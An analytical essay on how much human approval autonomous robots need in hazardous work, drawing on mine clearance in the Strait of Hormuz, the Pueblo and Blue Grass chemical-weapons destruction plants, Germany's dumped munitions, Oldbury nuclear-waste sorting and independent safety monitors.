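The AQS-20, the sonar meant to guide Barracuda, was apparently used in the Strait of Hormuz. The Western Journal's *Navy Sends Robots to Take Out Iranian Mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an uncrewed boat was towing one over strips of sea 100 feet wide. None of these accounts mentions Barracuda, which the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still listed as in development in its fiscal 2025 report, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. The Defender-Viper was on its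 way to the Middle East in June for a possible British and French mission, but that doesn't show that anyone used it in the strait.

Reuters reported in April that search vehicles normally send their data to crews outside the minefield, who identify the object and decide how to neutralise it. That account relied on former officers and industry specialists and was partly a prediction, but nothing in later reports suggests that a robot chose to detonate by itself. Captain David Chase, a retired officer working for the Chief of Naval Operations, said in February that "we are removing the man from the minefield", according to AFCEA. In the strait, however, divers were still swimming up to suspected mines. No American casualties have been reported.

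Whether confirmation slowed the work depends partly on whether it means checking that mines are present or approving their destruction. Retired Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan said that US forces had to check whether Iran had laid mines where it claimed to, and that this took time (Fox News' *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*). He was talking about searching the water, which would take just as long if robots could fire without approval. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in The Western Journal, thought the search could take a couple of weeks and neutralisation would take longer. The mine-hunting equipment on the Navy's littoral combat ships also needs four hours of maintenance and about 90 minutes of calibration before a mission, according to the analyst Ethan Connell in Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle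 East* (2026).

None of these sources gives the time operators spent on approvals, but a rough calculation suggests it was not the main delay. If there were 80 mines, the sonars detected ten suspicious objects for every mine, and each object took an operator ten minutes, the work would have taken about 133 hours over four months, which several teams could share. The calculation leaves out time lost to broken links, which might have been longer.

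Shipowners also need to believe that the strait is clear. Insurance for a typical supertanker could reach about $10 million, up to ten times the prewar level, according to Stephen. Vianello and Giorguli argue in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that neutralising the threat is not enough without an adequate level of assurance. A clear picture taken before each detonation would help show that the Navy had destroyed a mine and not a rock. This is a better reason to require pictures than to require approval, since a vehicle could store the picture and detonate without waiting for a person.

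### Veto supervision and its critics

The case for more autonomy is strongest in contested waters, where an enemy can shoot at the crews and jam their radios. Gibson and Wirstrom (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz is Showing us Why Mine Countermeasures Must Evolve*, argue that the traditional sequence (search, identify, return, confirm, neutralise) takes too long and brings people too close. Both are executives of VideoRay, which makes the Defender, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They want one system to do everything in a single trip beyond the horizon. Because links in such waters are unreliable, they propose moving from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who supervises a fully autonomous system.

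Their example is closer to authorisation than to the veto supervision this suggests. The vehicle travels to the target, inspects it and reports back, and an operator then authorises further investigation or neutralisation. As with bomb-disposal robots, the Navy could automate navigation and inspection and still require approval to fire.

A true veto works badly over a weak link. Suppose one message in five gets lost, and an operator reviewing 100 objects would approve 95 detonations and refuse 5. Under authorisation, about 19 approvals go missing, and the vehicles wait until the operator resends them. Under veto supervision, about one of the five "stop" messages goes missing, and a vehicle blows up something it should have left alone. Designers could make the vehicle check for a live link before it fires, but a broken link would then stop the mission, as it does under authorisation, and veto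 supervision would lose much of its appeal.

The record of existing equipment also supports caution. Connell told Military Times that in tests in clear water off Southern California, the Navy's detection systems sometimes reported more mines than were there and sometimes fewer. DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the Navy's current helicopter-launched neutraliser is effective. These systems are older than the winners of the 2026 competition, and some of their problems are mechanical. Mike Sparks, a retired minesweeper commander who was once sceptical of the new equipment, now expects it to succeed.

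Advance approval may be a better way to reduce dependence on a link, and influence sweeping, a form of mine clearance, already comes close to it. A vessel imitates the sound and magnetic field of a ship so that mines explode harmlessly. People decide which area to sweep, but nobody identifies or approves each mine. The risk of destroying the wrong object is low because rocks and pipelines don't respond to the signal. The Navy has an uncrewed boat that does this, though Military Times reported that it was available only 29% of the time in a 2022 assessment. Sweeping doesn't work on mines that explode only when a ship touches them.

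The Navy could adapt this approach for Barracuda, whose first job will be to find and destroy near-surface mines that another system has already detected. Sailors could study the survey data before launch and approve the destruction of a particular object within a set area and time. The area would have to be closed to ships and divers, and the vehicle would signal the sailors for help only if the object did not match the survey. The main danger would be finding the wrong object. The competition rules gave vehicles a starting position with a typical error of 5 to 10 metres, and the Navy's preferred standard was only a 60% or better chance of finding the target again. It would therefore be safer to start with near-surface mines than seabed mines, because open water contains fewer objects that a vehicle could mistake for a mine.

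## Munitions destruction plants: approving the process instead of each item

Advance approval already has a large precedent on land. Two US plants, at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, destroyed the last of the country's declared chemical weapons in 2023. Pueblo alone handled about 780,000 munitions, according to the *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) from PEO ACWA, the Pentagon office that ran both plants. In the published designs, robots took most of the munitions apart, drained them and washed them out without needing a person to approve each one. People had approved the process beforehand, after years of design reviews, tests and permit applications.

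### One shell through the Pueblo plant

A 155-millimetre shell at Pueblo weighed nearly 100 pounds (45 kg) and held a little more than a gallon of mustard agent, according to KUNC's *In Pueblo, America's Chemical Weapons Era Nears An End* (2019). Mustard blisters the skin and damages the eyes and airways. The National Research Council's *Interim Design Assessment for the Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005), an outside review for the Army, describes the planned route for such a shell. The finished plant differed in some details, but the official captions to footage of it at work (DVIDS's *B-Roll Captions Pueblo Colorado Chemical Weapons Destruction Video*) describe the same main stages.

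The shell came from a storage bunker, on a pallet with others of its type. A technician used a lifting aid to put it on a conveyor. In a blast-resistant room, a robotic arm carried it past stations that removed the nose closure and the burster, the explosive charge meant to scatter the agent. Engineers had programmed the arm by guiding it through its movements.

In a separate building, a second robot weighed the shell and turned it nose down over a ram. The ram crushed the empty burster tube so that the agent could drain, and water at 10,000 pounds per square inch (about 690 bar) washed out what was left. The robot then weighed the shell again. A furnace heated the casing to at least 1,000°F (538°C) for at least 15 minutes, while hot water broke down the agent in a reactor.

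The design set a condition for moving on from each of the critical steps:

| Next step | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open the transport vehicle | No agent in the air inside | People in protective gear find the leaking shell and overpack it |
| Send the drained shell to the furnace | The shell has lost enough weight | The robot washes it again or puts it on a reject stand |
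| Release the heated casing | No agent in the air around it | The casing goes back into the furnace |
| Send the treated liquid on | No agent in a sample | The liquid goes back to the reactor |

An interlock is a device that blocks a step until a condition is met. The council's account does not specify which of these conditions were enforced by interlocks and which relied on an operator. The difference matters because an operator who is behind schedule can skip a check but cannot easily bypass an interlock.

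People had made three of the four disposal decisions before a shell reached a robot. They had identified it in the Army's records, scheduled when it would go into the plant, and approved the method for destroying it. The machinery made only the decision to start on each shell. The robots had to check whether the shell weighed and behaved as one of its type should, but they never had to work out what it was.

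The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy all of these shells, so the plant also could not destroy one that somebody wanted to keep. The main danger was using the wrong method, such as crushing a shell that still had its burster inside. The National Research Council's *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot* (2005) describes two checks for bursters left in mustard shells. One machine would feel for the burster with a probe, and another would weigh the shell.

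Under the Blue Grass design, a shell passed the weight check if less than 2% of its agent remained. Since 2% of a gallon is about 75 millilitres, weighing alone could not prove that a shell was clean. The furnace was meant to destroy the remainder, and an air sample afterwards would show whether it had.

### When the line waited for people

The plant could safely repeat some steps without a person's approval, because a second wash or another 15 minutes in the furnace does not make a shell more dangerous. But applying more force to a stuck fuze might set it off. In the Blue Grass design, a robot that could not finish taking a shell apart would move it to a reject stand. The stand held up to three shells before the plant called in specialists in protective suits to finish the job by hand.

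The stand works as a simple escalation rule, holding shells until specialists can deal with them. The specialists can handle several shells in one entry, but partly dismantled shells stay in the room for longer. Entries were hard on workers, who at Pueblo could stay in the toxic area for only 90 minutes at a time and wore five layers of gloves, according to DeSmet's *Automated Disassembly of Deadly Weapons* (2024). The U.S. Army's *Chemical Agent Safety Team supports Pueblo plant* (2016) describes control-room operators and technicians rehearsing such entries before the plant opened.

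Sandia National Laboratories designed another US line, which takes grenades out of rocket warheads. Control-room staff watch live video while software looks for abnormalities, and when the software raises an alert, they decide whether there is a safety concern, according to ASDNews' *700,000 Submunitions Demilitarized by Sandia-designed Robotics* (2019). Each warhead holds 644 grenades, so requiring approval for every grenade would encourage rubber-stamping.

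A person who takes over from the machines can also create a hazard. The Blue Grass design cut each nerve-agent rocket into nine segments and sorted them into two buckets, one mainly for propellant and the other for aluminium parts. The propellant could catch fire if it met aluminium in the caustic solution meant to destroy it. At the peak rate, a bucket would pass through each airlock every 75 seconds. The National Research Council worried that operators who switched to manual control after an equipment failure might mix the segments or restart the line out of sequence. It recommended software protections as well as written procedures to prevent such mistakes.

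### Munitions outside the operating limits

The automatic process suited only munitions in roughly the condition its designers had expected. In 2015, a year before the main plant started, Pueblo began destroying the others in the Explosive Destruction System, a sealed vessel in which shaped explosive charges cut a munition open. Brent Haroldsen, who led the project at Sandia, said a few stockpile munitions are always leaking or damaged, and that the system would deal with those to keep the main plant moving (Sandia National Laboratories' *Explosive Destruction System begins first stockpile project*).

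The programme expected about 1,300 such munitions over five years, starting with 560 it had already set aside, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Explosive Destruction System Begins Eliminating Chemical Weapons*. That would have been about one in every 600 munitions. The vessel could take six a day, and staff had to analyse a vapour sample before opening the vessel.

At Blue Grass the exceptions included all the mustard shells, which made up 15% of the munitions at the site. Under the 2005 design, robots would have taken these shells apart, but the agent in a significant number of them had turned solid. The plant therefore sent all 15,492 to a static detonation chamber, which heats munitions until they explode or burn, according to PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026). This also meant that nobody had to sort the shells with solid agent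 from those with liquid agent.

The plan for leaking rockets changed in a similar way. In May 2005, Blue Grass had 91 of them in overpacks and planned to put them through the ordinary machines after all the sound ones. By January 2023 there were about 200, and the plant was preparing to destroy them in a second, larger detonation chamber instead (WEKU's *Ramp-up of new nerve munition detonation chamber continues this week* (2023)).

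Pueblo's mortar rounds needed a new machine. DeSmet, whose company CRG Automation supplied it, writes that engineers first built an X-ray device to find the rounds with the most solidified agent. Some rounds had also built up pressure and frothed when opened. The new machine put a vacuum tube into the round to catch the froth, then washed the inside while turning the round back and forth. Plant staff tested it at the factory before it went to Colorado. PEO ACWA's table lists only detonation methods for the mortar rounds, so the plant probably used both detonation and the new machine.

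In all these cases, people found that the munitions differed from the design assumptions and approved another process rather than leaving the robots to improvise. Advance approval needs people to revise the process in this way, and it needs instruments that can show when an item is outside the limits. Those instruments can fail too. DeSmet reports that the sensors on the new mortar machines began to corrode about five weeks before the work was due to end, and that staff rebuilt the machines while the plant kept running.

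### Leaks and stoppages at Pueblo

The main plant at Pueblo had been running for a few months when hazardous waste leaked in November 2016. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the waste was a by-product of the destruction process and contained no mustard, and that work resumed on 9 January 2017. Three days after the leak, rainwater also got through a liner in a part of the plant that was not in use.

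A longer halt began that September, after the plant had destroyed more than 43,000 shells. A storage tank was leaking, a spill-containment liner was torn, and pipes were vibrating enough to threaten the pumps. Some repairs required extensive engineering, and most operations did not restart until the following June (KUNC's *US Resumes Destroying Obsolete Chemical Weapons At Pueblo Facility* (2018)).

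In May 2019 staff found liquid seeping from a tank. Less than 8 ounces (about a quarter of a litre) had escaped, and it again contained no chemical agent, according to Colorado Politics' *Pueblo chemical-weapons destruction plant halted by seep from tank* (2019). The plant stayed shut until 12 June.

These reports describe problems with tanks, liners and pipes, and none describes a robot mishandling a shell. Requiring a person to approve each shell would not have kept a tank from leaking. But press reports mainly cover halts that the Army announced, so they can't show how often the robots dropped or jammed something.

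Pueblo could close for weeks over a cupful of liquid because it had a good hold state. The remaining shells could stay in their bunkers, where most had been for decades. Waiting still had drawbacks, since old munitions keep deteriorating and the treaty deadline was 30 September 2023. Kim Jackson, the plant's manager, told DeSmet that Pueblo had at one point been on course to finish in the late 2020s.

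In the National Research Council's *Assessment of Approaches for Using Process Safety Metrics* (2011), a committee reviewed 121 events at earlier chemical-weapons plants. It noted that Pueblo and Blue Grass would use several machines that no plant had used before, and thought it reasonable to expect more events early in operations and perhaps a larger share of design faults.

### What the approval rested on

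The most important requirement was a catalogued stock. Pueblo had three types of munition, all filled with mustard, and Blue Grass had a handful of types with known fillings. The catalogue was more reliable about a shell's type than its physical state, as the solidified mustard showed. But when an item's expected weight is on record, weighing it can at least reveal a discrepancy.

Testing took years. Construction at Pueblo began in 2004 and the final testing phase in 2010, but the main plant did not take its first shells until 2016. In February 2019 it was still finishing its pilot tests and did not yet have its final operating permit, according to Bechtel's *Plant Safely Neutralizes Chemical Weapons* (2019). At Blue Grass, the main plant started nearly five years after construction was largely complete.

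Some of the tests used harmless stand-ins, such as the simulated warheads planned for Blue Grass. The National Research Council wanted the designers to try these sooner, because problems found in final testing could force late design changes. Other tests used real munitions, which are more dangerous but can reveal problems that stand-ins would not, such as frothing when a round is opened. In March 2010 a team in Alabama began removing explosives from mustard-filled mortar rounds in a building laid out like part of the Pueblo plant (U.S. Army's *Anniston Tests New Equipment for Pueblo Project* (2010)).

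The engineers also had to predict what might go wrong, and they did so inconsistently. They listed 90 technical risks at Pueblo and scored each by multiplying a probability from 1 to 5 by a consequence from 0.2 to 1. They classed scores up to 1 as low. The National Research Council pointed out that the scores mainly reflected cost and delay, and that similar accidents received different scores. The engineers gave a gas explosion in the metal-parts furnace a probability of 2 and a consequence of 0.45, for a score of 0.9, or low. They gave a failure in explosives handling a consequence of 0.8, which would have raised the furnace explosion's score to 1.6, or medium.

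Another weakness of the scale is that an accident with the lowest probability score can never rank above low, even if the accident would kill everyone in the building. The council nevertheless judged that the team had identified the major technical risks. Under advance approval, a mistake in this analysis can affect thousands of items before anyone notices, so the analysis deserves at least as much scrutiny as the robots.

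Containment limited the damage from hazards the analysis missed. The robots removed explosives inside rooms built to withstand a blast, and the agent went to a separate building so that an explosion would be less likely to release it. The plant treated the air from its process areas before releasing it. A robot that made a mistake in the plant would probably wreck a machine and stop production, whereas one that fired at the wrong suitcase in a railway station could kill bystanders. Engineers can also use a safety integrity level to set a numerical limit on how often such a protection may fail.

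Outsiders also checked the work. Colorado's environment department issued the hazardous waste permit, whose requirements covered even the routine replacement of hoses, according to DVIDS. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's enforcement body, oversaw the destruction. An incident at an older plant in Utah shows why measurements matter more than paperwork. In May 1997 three bomb casings arrived there with certificates of decontamination, but a detector found a low level of nerve-agent vapour inside, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Chemical Events at Army Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities* (2002).

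Pueblo still employed more than 1,600 people at its peak. Because the process was approved in advance, they did not have to approve each shell, but the plant needed them to load the conveyors, repair the machines and deal with exceptions.

### Germany's dumped munitions

Germany plans to use a floating plant on munitions that meet few of these conditions. Up to 1.6 million tonnes lie in its part of the North and Baltic Seas, including about 300,000 tonnes in the Baltic. The Allies dumped most of these munitions after the Second World War. According to a July 2026 iDNES.cz report that drew on the news agency DPA, the platform would destroy recovered munitions at sea, starting in the Baltic, and is expected to enter service in the second half of 2028. Developing and building it would cost €78 million, and operating it, including surveys and recovery, would cost about €70 million a year.

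The environment ministry intended to award the contract in the third quarter of 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Germany Launches Cleanup to Remove Dumped Munitions From WWI and WWII* reports that the government has already contracted for the platform's construction and operation, but it doesn't name the contractor. Neither report says how much of the work will be automatic or who will decide what to do with a doubtful item.

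Most of these munitions came from factories, so experts should recognise many of the types. But they don't know in advance which type each item is, whereas Pueblo's staff knew which type was on each pallet. Researchers can map munitions buried under sand by their magnetism, but a magnetic reading doesn't show whether a fuze is still dangerous. Weight is also a poor check, because a corroded casing may have lost metal and explosive and taken in water. A robot would have to identify each item from its remains, a problem that also arises in sorting old nuclear waste.

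A weakened casing could break in the gripper during lifting and release its contents, so a person may need to approve the recovery as well as the destruction, as with the bottle of picric acid. At Pueblo, the Army had decades to inspect the shells in its bunkers before anyone had to move them into the plant.

The German plant has the advantage of time. The main danger iDNES.cz describes is the slow release of toxic substances such as TNT, so a few more minutes hardly matter after 80 years. The platform is meant to destroy only about 750 tonnes a year. If the average item weighed as much as a 155-millimetre shell at Pueblo, that would be about 45 items a day, and a specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need less than eight hours a day. Pueblo, by comparison, averaged roughly 300 munitions a day over about seven years, including stoppages.

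At that rate, case-by-case approval would be practical, and it would be the safer way to begin. Checking the specialists' decisions against what the plant found when it opened each item would gradually build the catalogue that is missing for dumped munitions. The operators could then seek advance approval for one well-known type at a time, with limits on corrosion and on what an X-ray may show.

The slow pace also creates pressure to automate. At 750 tonnes a year, a single platform would need 400 years to clear the German Baltic alone. Experts cited by iDNES.cz expect the work to take decades, possibly more than a century, even if not everything has to come up. More platforms would shorten this, but each would need its own specialists unless the approved limits had widened by then. Each would also need somewhere to hold doubtful items. Returning an item to a marked position on the seabed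 could be safer than keeping it on deck, if its casing is strong enough to be lifted again.

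## Sorting nuclear waste: mistakes that surface later

A robot that sorts old nuclear waste often has to identify items from their remains, as Germany's floating plant will, but its mistakes are much harder to notice. If it drops a piece of metal into the wrong container, no explosion reveals the mistake. The container is closed and stored, and someone may find the error years later or never. Britain is building a sorting robot called Auto-SAS (short for autonomous sorting and segregation) for the former Oldbury nuclear power station in South Gloucestershire.

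### What the Oldbury robot will decide

Oldbury's vaults contain fuel element debris, which housed the nuclear fuel while the station was running. Workers in full protective gear now sort it by reaching over thick walls with gripper tools, according to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*. Auto-SAS will use several sensors to categorise each item, and robotic arms will then pick it up and put it on a disposal route, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste*.

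The main choice at Oldbury is between low-level and intermediate-level waste. In Britain, low-level waste has at most 4 gigabecquerels of alpha activity and 12 gigabecquerels of beta and gamma activity per tonne (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second). Intermediate-level waste exceeds either limit but gives off too little heat to affect the design of a storage facility. Because the limits apply per tonne, one small item can change the category of a whole box. For example, a bolt with 15 gigabecquerels of gamma activity would turn a one-tonne box of otherwise clean metal into intermediate-level waste.

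The authority does not list the sensors. Veolia Nuclear Solutions, which developed a different sorting system, describes a typical set in *Beyond Manual Handling*. Cameras and software identify the object, a gamma spectrometer shows which radioactive elements it contains, and X-ray fluorescence shows what it is made of. Alpha contamination is harder to find because alpha particles travel only a few centimetres in air and a layer of dirt can stop them.

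People decide when to retrieve the waste and which disposal routes exist. The robot decides what each item is, which determines its route, and starts moving it. An arm can easily take an item back out while the container is open, so sealing the container is the step that counts as disposal.

### The price of caution

British sites already deal cautiously with doubtful items. Sorting by hand is complex and hazardous, so they class mixed waste as intermediate-level or plutonium-contaminated, even if much of it is less radioactive. The waste then takes up expensive storage and disposal space that it doesn't need. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority forecasts that robotic sorting could save hundreds of millions of pounds.

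The two mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose that sending a low-level item down the intermediate-level route wastes £100, while sending an intermediate-level item down the low-level route costs £10,000 on average, because somebody may have to find the item and repack the container. The robot should then choose the low-level route only if the chance that the item is intermediate-level is below about 1%. These figures are invented, but a real sorter needs a rule like this, and the rule works only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right.

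Moving people away from the waste doesn't require automating the classification. *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants*, from Tomorrow's World Today, describes a second trial at Oldbury in which robotic arms copy the movements of an operator's hands and let the operator feel resistance when the gripper closes. These arms also move people away from the waste, but the operator still makes every decision. Worker safety is therefore a weaker reason to let software classify the items than cost, speed or consistency.

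### The project in October 2026

Auto-SAS is still in its first phase, which runs from June 2025 to August 2027 and is meant to produce a working system in a place without radioactive material. ARCTEC, a joint venture of the engineering companies AtkinsRéalis and Createc, won the £4,997,500 contract, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *PROVISION OF AUTONOMOUS WASTE SORTING AND SEGREGATION Auto SAS* (2025). The authority has committed up to £9.5 million over four years for both phases.

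Testing should start around mid-2027, according to Tomorrow's World Today. The demonstration with real debris is due in early 2028, according to PoliticsHome's industry-supplied article *Innovation in Nuclear Decommissioning Driving Britain’s Clean Energy Future*. The contractor's project page gives a completion date of 2025, which can't refer to the work at Oldbury.

The same AtkinsRéalis page describes a system that identifies, classifies and sorts items "without direct human intervention". This would be advance approval, and the tender sets out the checks it is supposed to depend on. ARCTEC must pass a factory acceptance test and satisfy the safety and design process of Nuclear Restoration Services, which runs the site. Further acceptance tests and a limited number of operating cycles follow installation, according to Stotles' *PROVISION OF AUTONOMOUS WASTE SORTING AND SEGREGATION Auto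 SAS*.

The published plans are much less clear about the operators. They describe people who will no longer handle waste and will learn new skills, but don't specify who decides about an item that the sensors cannot classify. Among other suppliers' systems, the one in Innovative Physics' *From Waste Chaos to Compliance* quarantines uncertain items, and Veolia's lets an operator take over the arm by remote control.

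Auto-SAS will probably need both. With a shielded quarantine bin, the robot could keep working while doubtful items wait, and an operator could examine several of them in one session, much as specialists would have emptied the reject stand at Blue Grass. If the bin fills up in an hour, the robot should stop, because the waste has probably changed or a sensor has failed.

### Why nobody notices

Once a container is closed, its walls and the other waste inside absorb much of the radiation from a misplaced item. Opening the container to check would expose workers, so they need a good reason. Britain has no deep repository for its intermediate-level waste yet, so containers may stay in storage for decades before anyone has cause to question what is in them.

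Meanwhile the robot can repeat its mistake. If it sorts 200 items a day and gets one in 500 wrong, it will misplace about 100 of the 50,000 items it handles in a working year. Nobody would know which containers they were in. After a wrong detonation, by contrast, the team at least knows that something is wrong before the next one.

Good records make such errors easier to trace. Innovative Physics says its database keeps an image of every item in its bin, and AtkinsRéalis also promises a traceable record. These records need to include the original measurements. If they contain only the label "low-level", engineers who discover in 2035 that a detector was reading too low in 2028 will have to suspect every container from that year. With the original gamma spectra, they could correct the readings, reclassify the waste and draw up a short list of containers to open, although they still couldn't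 identify a property that no sensor had measured.

Inspectors can also remeasure a random sample of items with a different instrument before the lid goes on. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, inspectors have to check about 300 items if 1% are wrong, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a robot that is often wrong, but it finds rare mistakes poorly, and those may be the serious ones.

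Requiring a person to approve every item would help less than it does in bomb disposal. People cannot see radioactivity, so the approver would mostly rely on the same instrument readings as the software. A person is more likely to notice something that doesn't belong in the debris, such as a battery or a bottle of liquid. Requiring approval for each container, just before it is sealed, would make more sense. The approver could check the pictures, the total activity, the weight and the list of quarantined items, then make one decision instead of possibly hundreds.

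### The drum that burst in New Mexico

The best-known packing error in nuclear waste came to light only about ten weeks after the drum was packed, when it burst and released radioactive material on 14 February 2014. The drum was at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres underground, where the United States buries waste from its weapons programme that is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements.

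The drum came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where workers had packed it by hand. It contained nitrate salts, which are oxidisers and help other substances burn. The workers had to add an absorbent for the liquid. A mineral one would have been suitable, but they used a wheat-based cat litter, which is organic and can act as fuel. The US Department of Energy's accident investigation board concluded in 2015 that the organic material and the salts had reacted and heated up until the drum failed.

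People made this error without any robots involved. The workers were following the laboratory's written procedure, which called for an organic absorbent although its specialists had recommended a mineral one. Los Alamos packed hundreds of other drums with similar mixtures. In the terms used for robots, this was a failure of advance approval, because people approved a faulty procedure that others then followed repeatedly.

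Nobody was underground when the drum burst. An air monitor detected the radiation, and the ventilation system switched to filters without human approval. Some contamination still leaked past the dampers, and more than 20 workers on the surface took in small amounts. The repository didn't resume burying waste until January 2017, starting with what was already at the site, and it accepted no new shipments until that April. The department's first recovery plan put the cost at $242 million, not including a new ventilation system. A Los Angeles Times analysis in 2016 estimated the long-term total could exceed $2 billion.

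An inexpensive automatic check could have caught the mistake. The packing station would scan the barcode on each bag of absorbent and check the product against the drum's recorded contents, using a table of substances that must not be mixed. "Organic" and "nitrate" would be an obvious pair to include in the table, so the station would not release the drum.

But the table would have to come from chemists, not the packing procedure. A machine that only checked whether workers had followed the procedure would have passed all of these drums, and so would a supervisor with the same checklist. Temperature sensors on drums held back before shipment might have given a second warning, though perhaps not long in advance.

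Auto-SAS will sort different waste, but the accident matters for its design because the drum's chemical contents caused it. A sorter that measured only radioactivity could assign every item to the correct category and still put together two items that react with each other.

### A simple controller that can stop a complex one

The barcode check is an example of an independent safety monitor, a small controller that watches a larger system and can stop it. The monitor is simple enough for engineers to examine everything it might do, even if the larger system uses machine learning or statistical methods whose behaviour nobody can check exhaustively.

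*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a monitor built for a small four-wheeled inspection robot. Ordinary navigation software plans the route and sends speed commands to the wheels. The monitor's only rule is to stop the robot if its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A third program, between the navigation software and the wheels, normally passes the speed commands on unchanged, but replaces them with zero when the monitor signals a stop.

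The team then checked this arrangement mathematically. One tool confirmed, for every possible run of the monitor's program, that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. Another proved that a model of the program in the middle sends only zero speed after a stop request. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the monitor had to step in repeatedly, even after the team adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot clear of the walls. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the researchers moved an obstacle into its way.

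The proofs use the word "eventually", which sets no time limit, because the checking tool could not express "immediately". The evidence on speed therefore comes only from the tests. Even a short delay can matter, since a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The monitor also shares its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so a dirty scanner could mislead both. Benjumea and colleagues say that a final version should have separate hardware and sensors.

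For a waste sorter, the equivalent could be a second radiation detector at the mouth of the low-level container, with its own wiring and a gate that stays shut if the reading is too high. The detector wouldn't need to identify the items. If the sorter wrongly passed one intermediate-level item in 100 and the gate missed one in 100, only one in 10,000 would get through, provided the two failures were unrelated. Sometimes they would be related, because a highly radioactive fragment inside a thick steel tube could give both detectors a low reading. The gate would add almost no protection against such items.

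### When the monitor ignores the operator

A monitor that can overrule software can also overrule a person. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, modelled a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation at four points. Its monitor has three modes:

- In patrol mode, the robot follows its route at full speed and accepts steering and speed commands from the operator.
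- If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the robot enters caution mode and continues along its route more slowly.
- If the radiation exceeds a second, higher threshold, the robot enters emergency mode, halts, and waits for someone to recover it.

To prevent unsafe overrides, the monitor ignores the operator's commands in caution and emergency modes. The work consists of formal models of an illustrative scenario, and nobody has deployed this controller in a nuclear store.

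This design moves human authority from the operator to the people who set the thresholds, and there is a good argument for that. An operator who is behind schedule may be tempted to drive on through a hot spot, while the people who set the thresholds had time to think about them. The monitor's power is also limited because, like the drone watching a bomb cordon, it can prevent an action but can't start a disposal.

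In emergency mode, the robot halts where it has just measured dangerous radiation, which may damage its electronics, and someone may have to go in and fetch it. If the cause was a faulty sensor, that person takes the risk needlessly. Benjumea and colleagues similarly warn that their own robot might stop right beside a hazard. In caution mode, the robot keeps moving, but an operator who saw a puddle ahead that the robot had not detected could not steer around it.

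For a robot that handles waste, a monitor should therefore treat the operator's commands differently according to what they do:

| Operator's command | Monitor's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Always accept | A mistaken stop usually costs only time |
| Set the item down or back away | Accept at low speed, if the path is clear | The robot may be holding a leaking item or standing in high radiation |
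| Continue or speed up | Refuse until the reading falls | This is the override that the monitor exists to prevent |
| Change the threshold | Accept only with a second person's approval and a written record | The sensor may be faulty, but the operator may also be in a hurry |

A "stop" command can cause harm, since an arm that halts with a heavy drum in the air has to keep holding it. Engineers therefore have to choose a hold state for the monitor to use at each stage of the work before the robot starts.

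They also have to make sure they have proved the right thing. The patrol study lists a formula that is supposed to guarantee that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. Read literally, the formula requires only that the robot be in emergency mode at some point while radiation is critical. It could be true even if the monitor missed an earlier critical reading. The study closes much of this gap with a separate check that links each reading to the right speed, but a regulator who saw only the summary would not know the second check was needed.

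### What the British regulator expects

Auto-SAS will need a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) set out its expectations for AI in a joint paper with the Canadian and US nuclear regulators. As Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise it, the amount of evidence should rise with the system's autonomy and with the harm it could do. Designers should separate the AI from other parts of the plant, so that a fault in one does not spread to the others. People need explanations they can use, ways to intervene, and a record of when control passed between person and machine. The operating company has to watch for gradual changes in the AI's performance and keep the safety case up to date.

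These principles leave the company to justify figures such as the acceptable share of misplaced items. More specific requests came from a September 2024 workshop where ONR and five other British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed autonomous inspection robots. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that participants wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They also wanted the safety case to cover fallback modes, state its assumptions, deal with foreseeable misuse by operators, and guarantee that operators can intervene when needed. The report names the speakers but does not attribute responses to particular bodies, so the requests cannot be taken as ONR's own position.

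The patrol study argues that its monitor meets the regulators' principles, because the designers modelled the handovers explicitly and showed that no operator command can bypass the limits. But the monitor ignores the operator, which seems to violate the last principle, and the study's argument addresses the concern about misuse better than the concern about intervention. A sorter whose monitor refuses dangerous commands but always accepts "stop" would address both well.

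Independence is a harder test for current designs. Safe-ROS would not pass it yet because of the shared scanner, and Auto-SAS would fail if one radiation detector both classified the items and guarded the container. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general an unresolved problem. One of their examples is a robot arm for catching space debris. Its monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, but some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

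Oldbury could have a similar gap between its two phases. Tests on clean metal can show whether the arm grips well and the cameras recognise parts, but not how well the detectors measure one piece of debris beside a pile of radioactive debris. Evidence from the first phase would support letting the robot move real waste, but not yet letting it seal low-level containers without a person's approval. People should remeasure every container during the first cycles, and reduce the checks only for types of item that the robot has a good record with.

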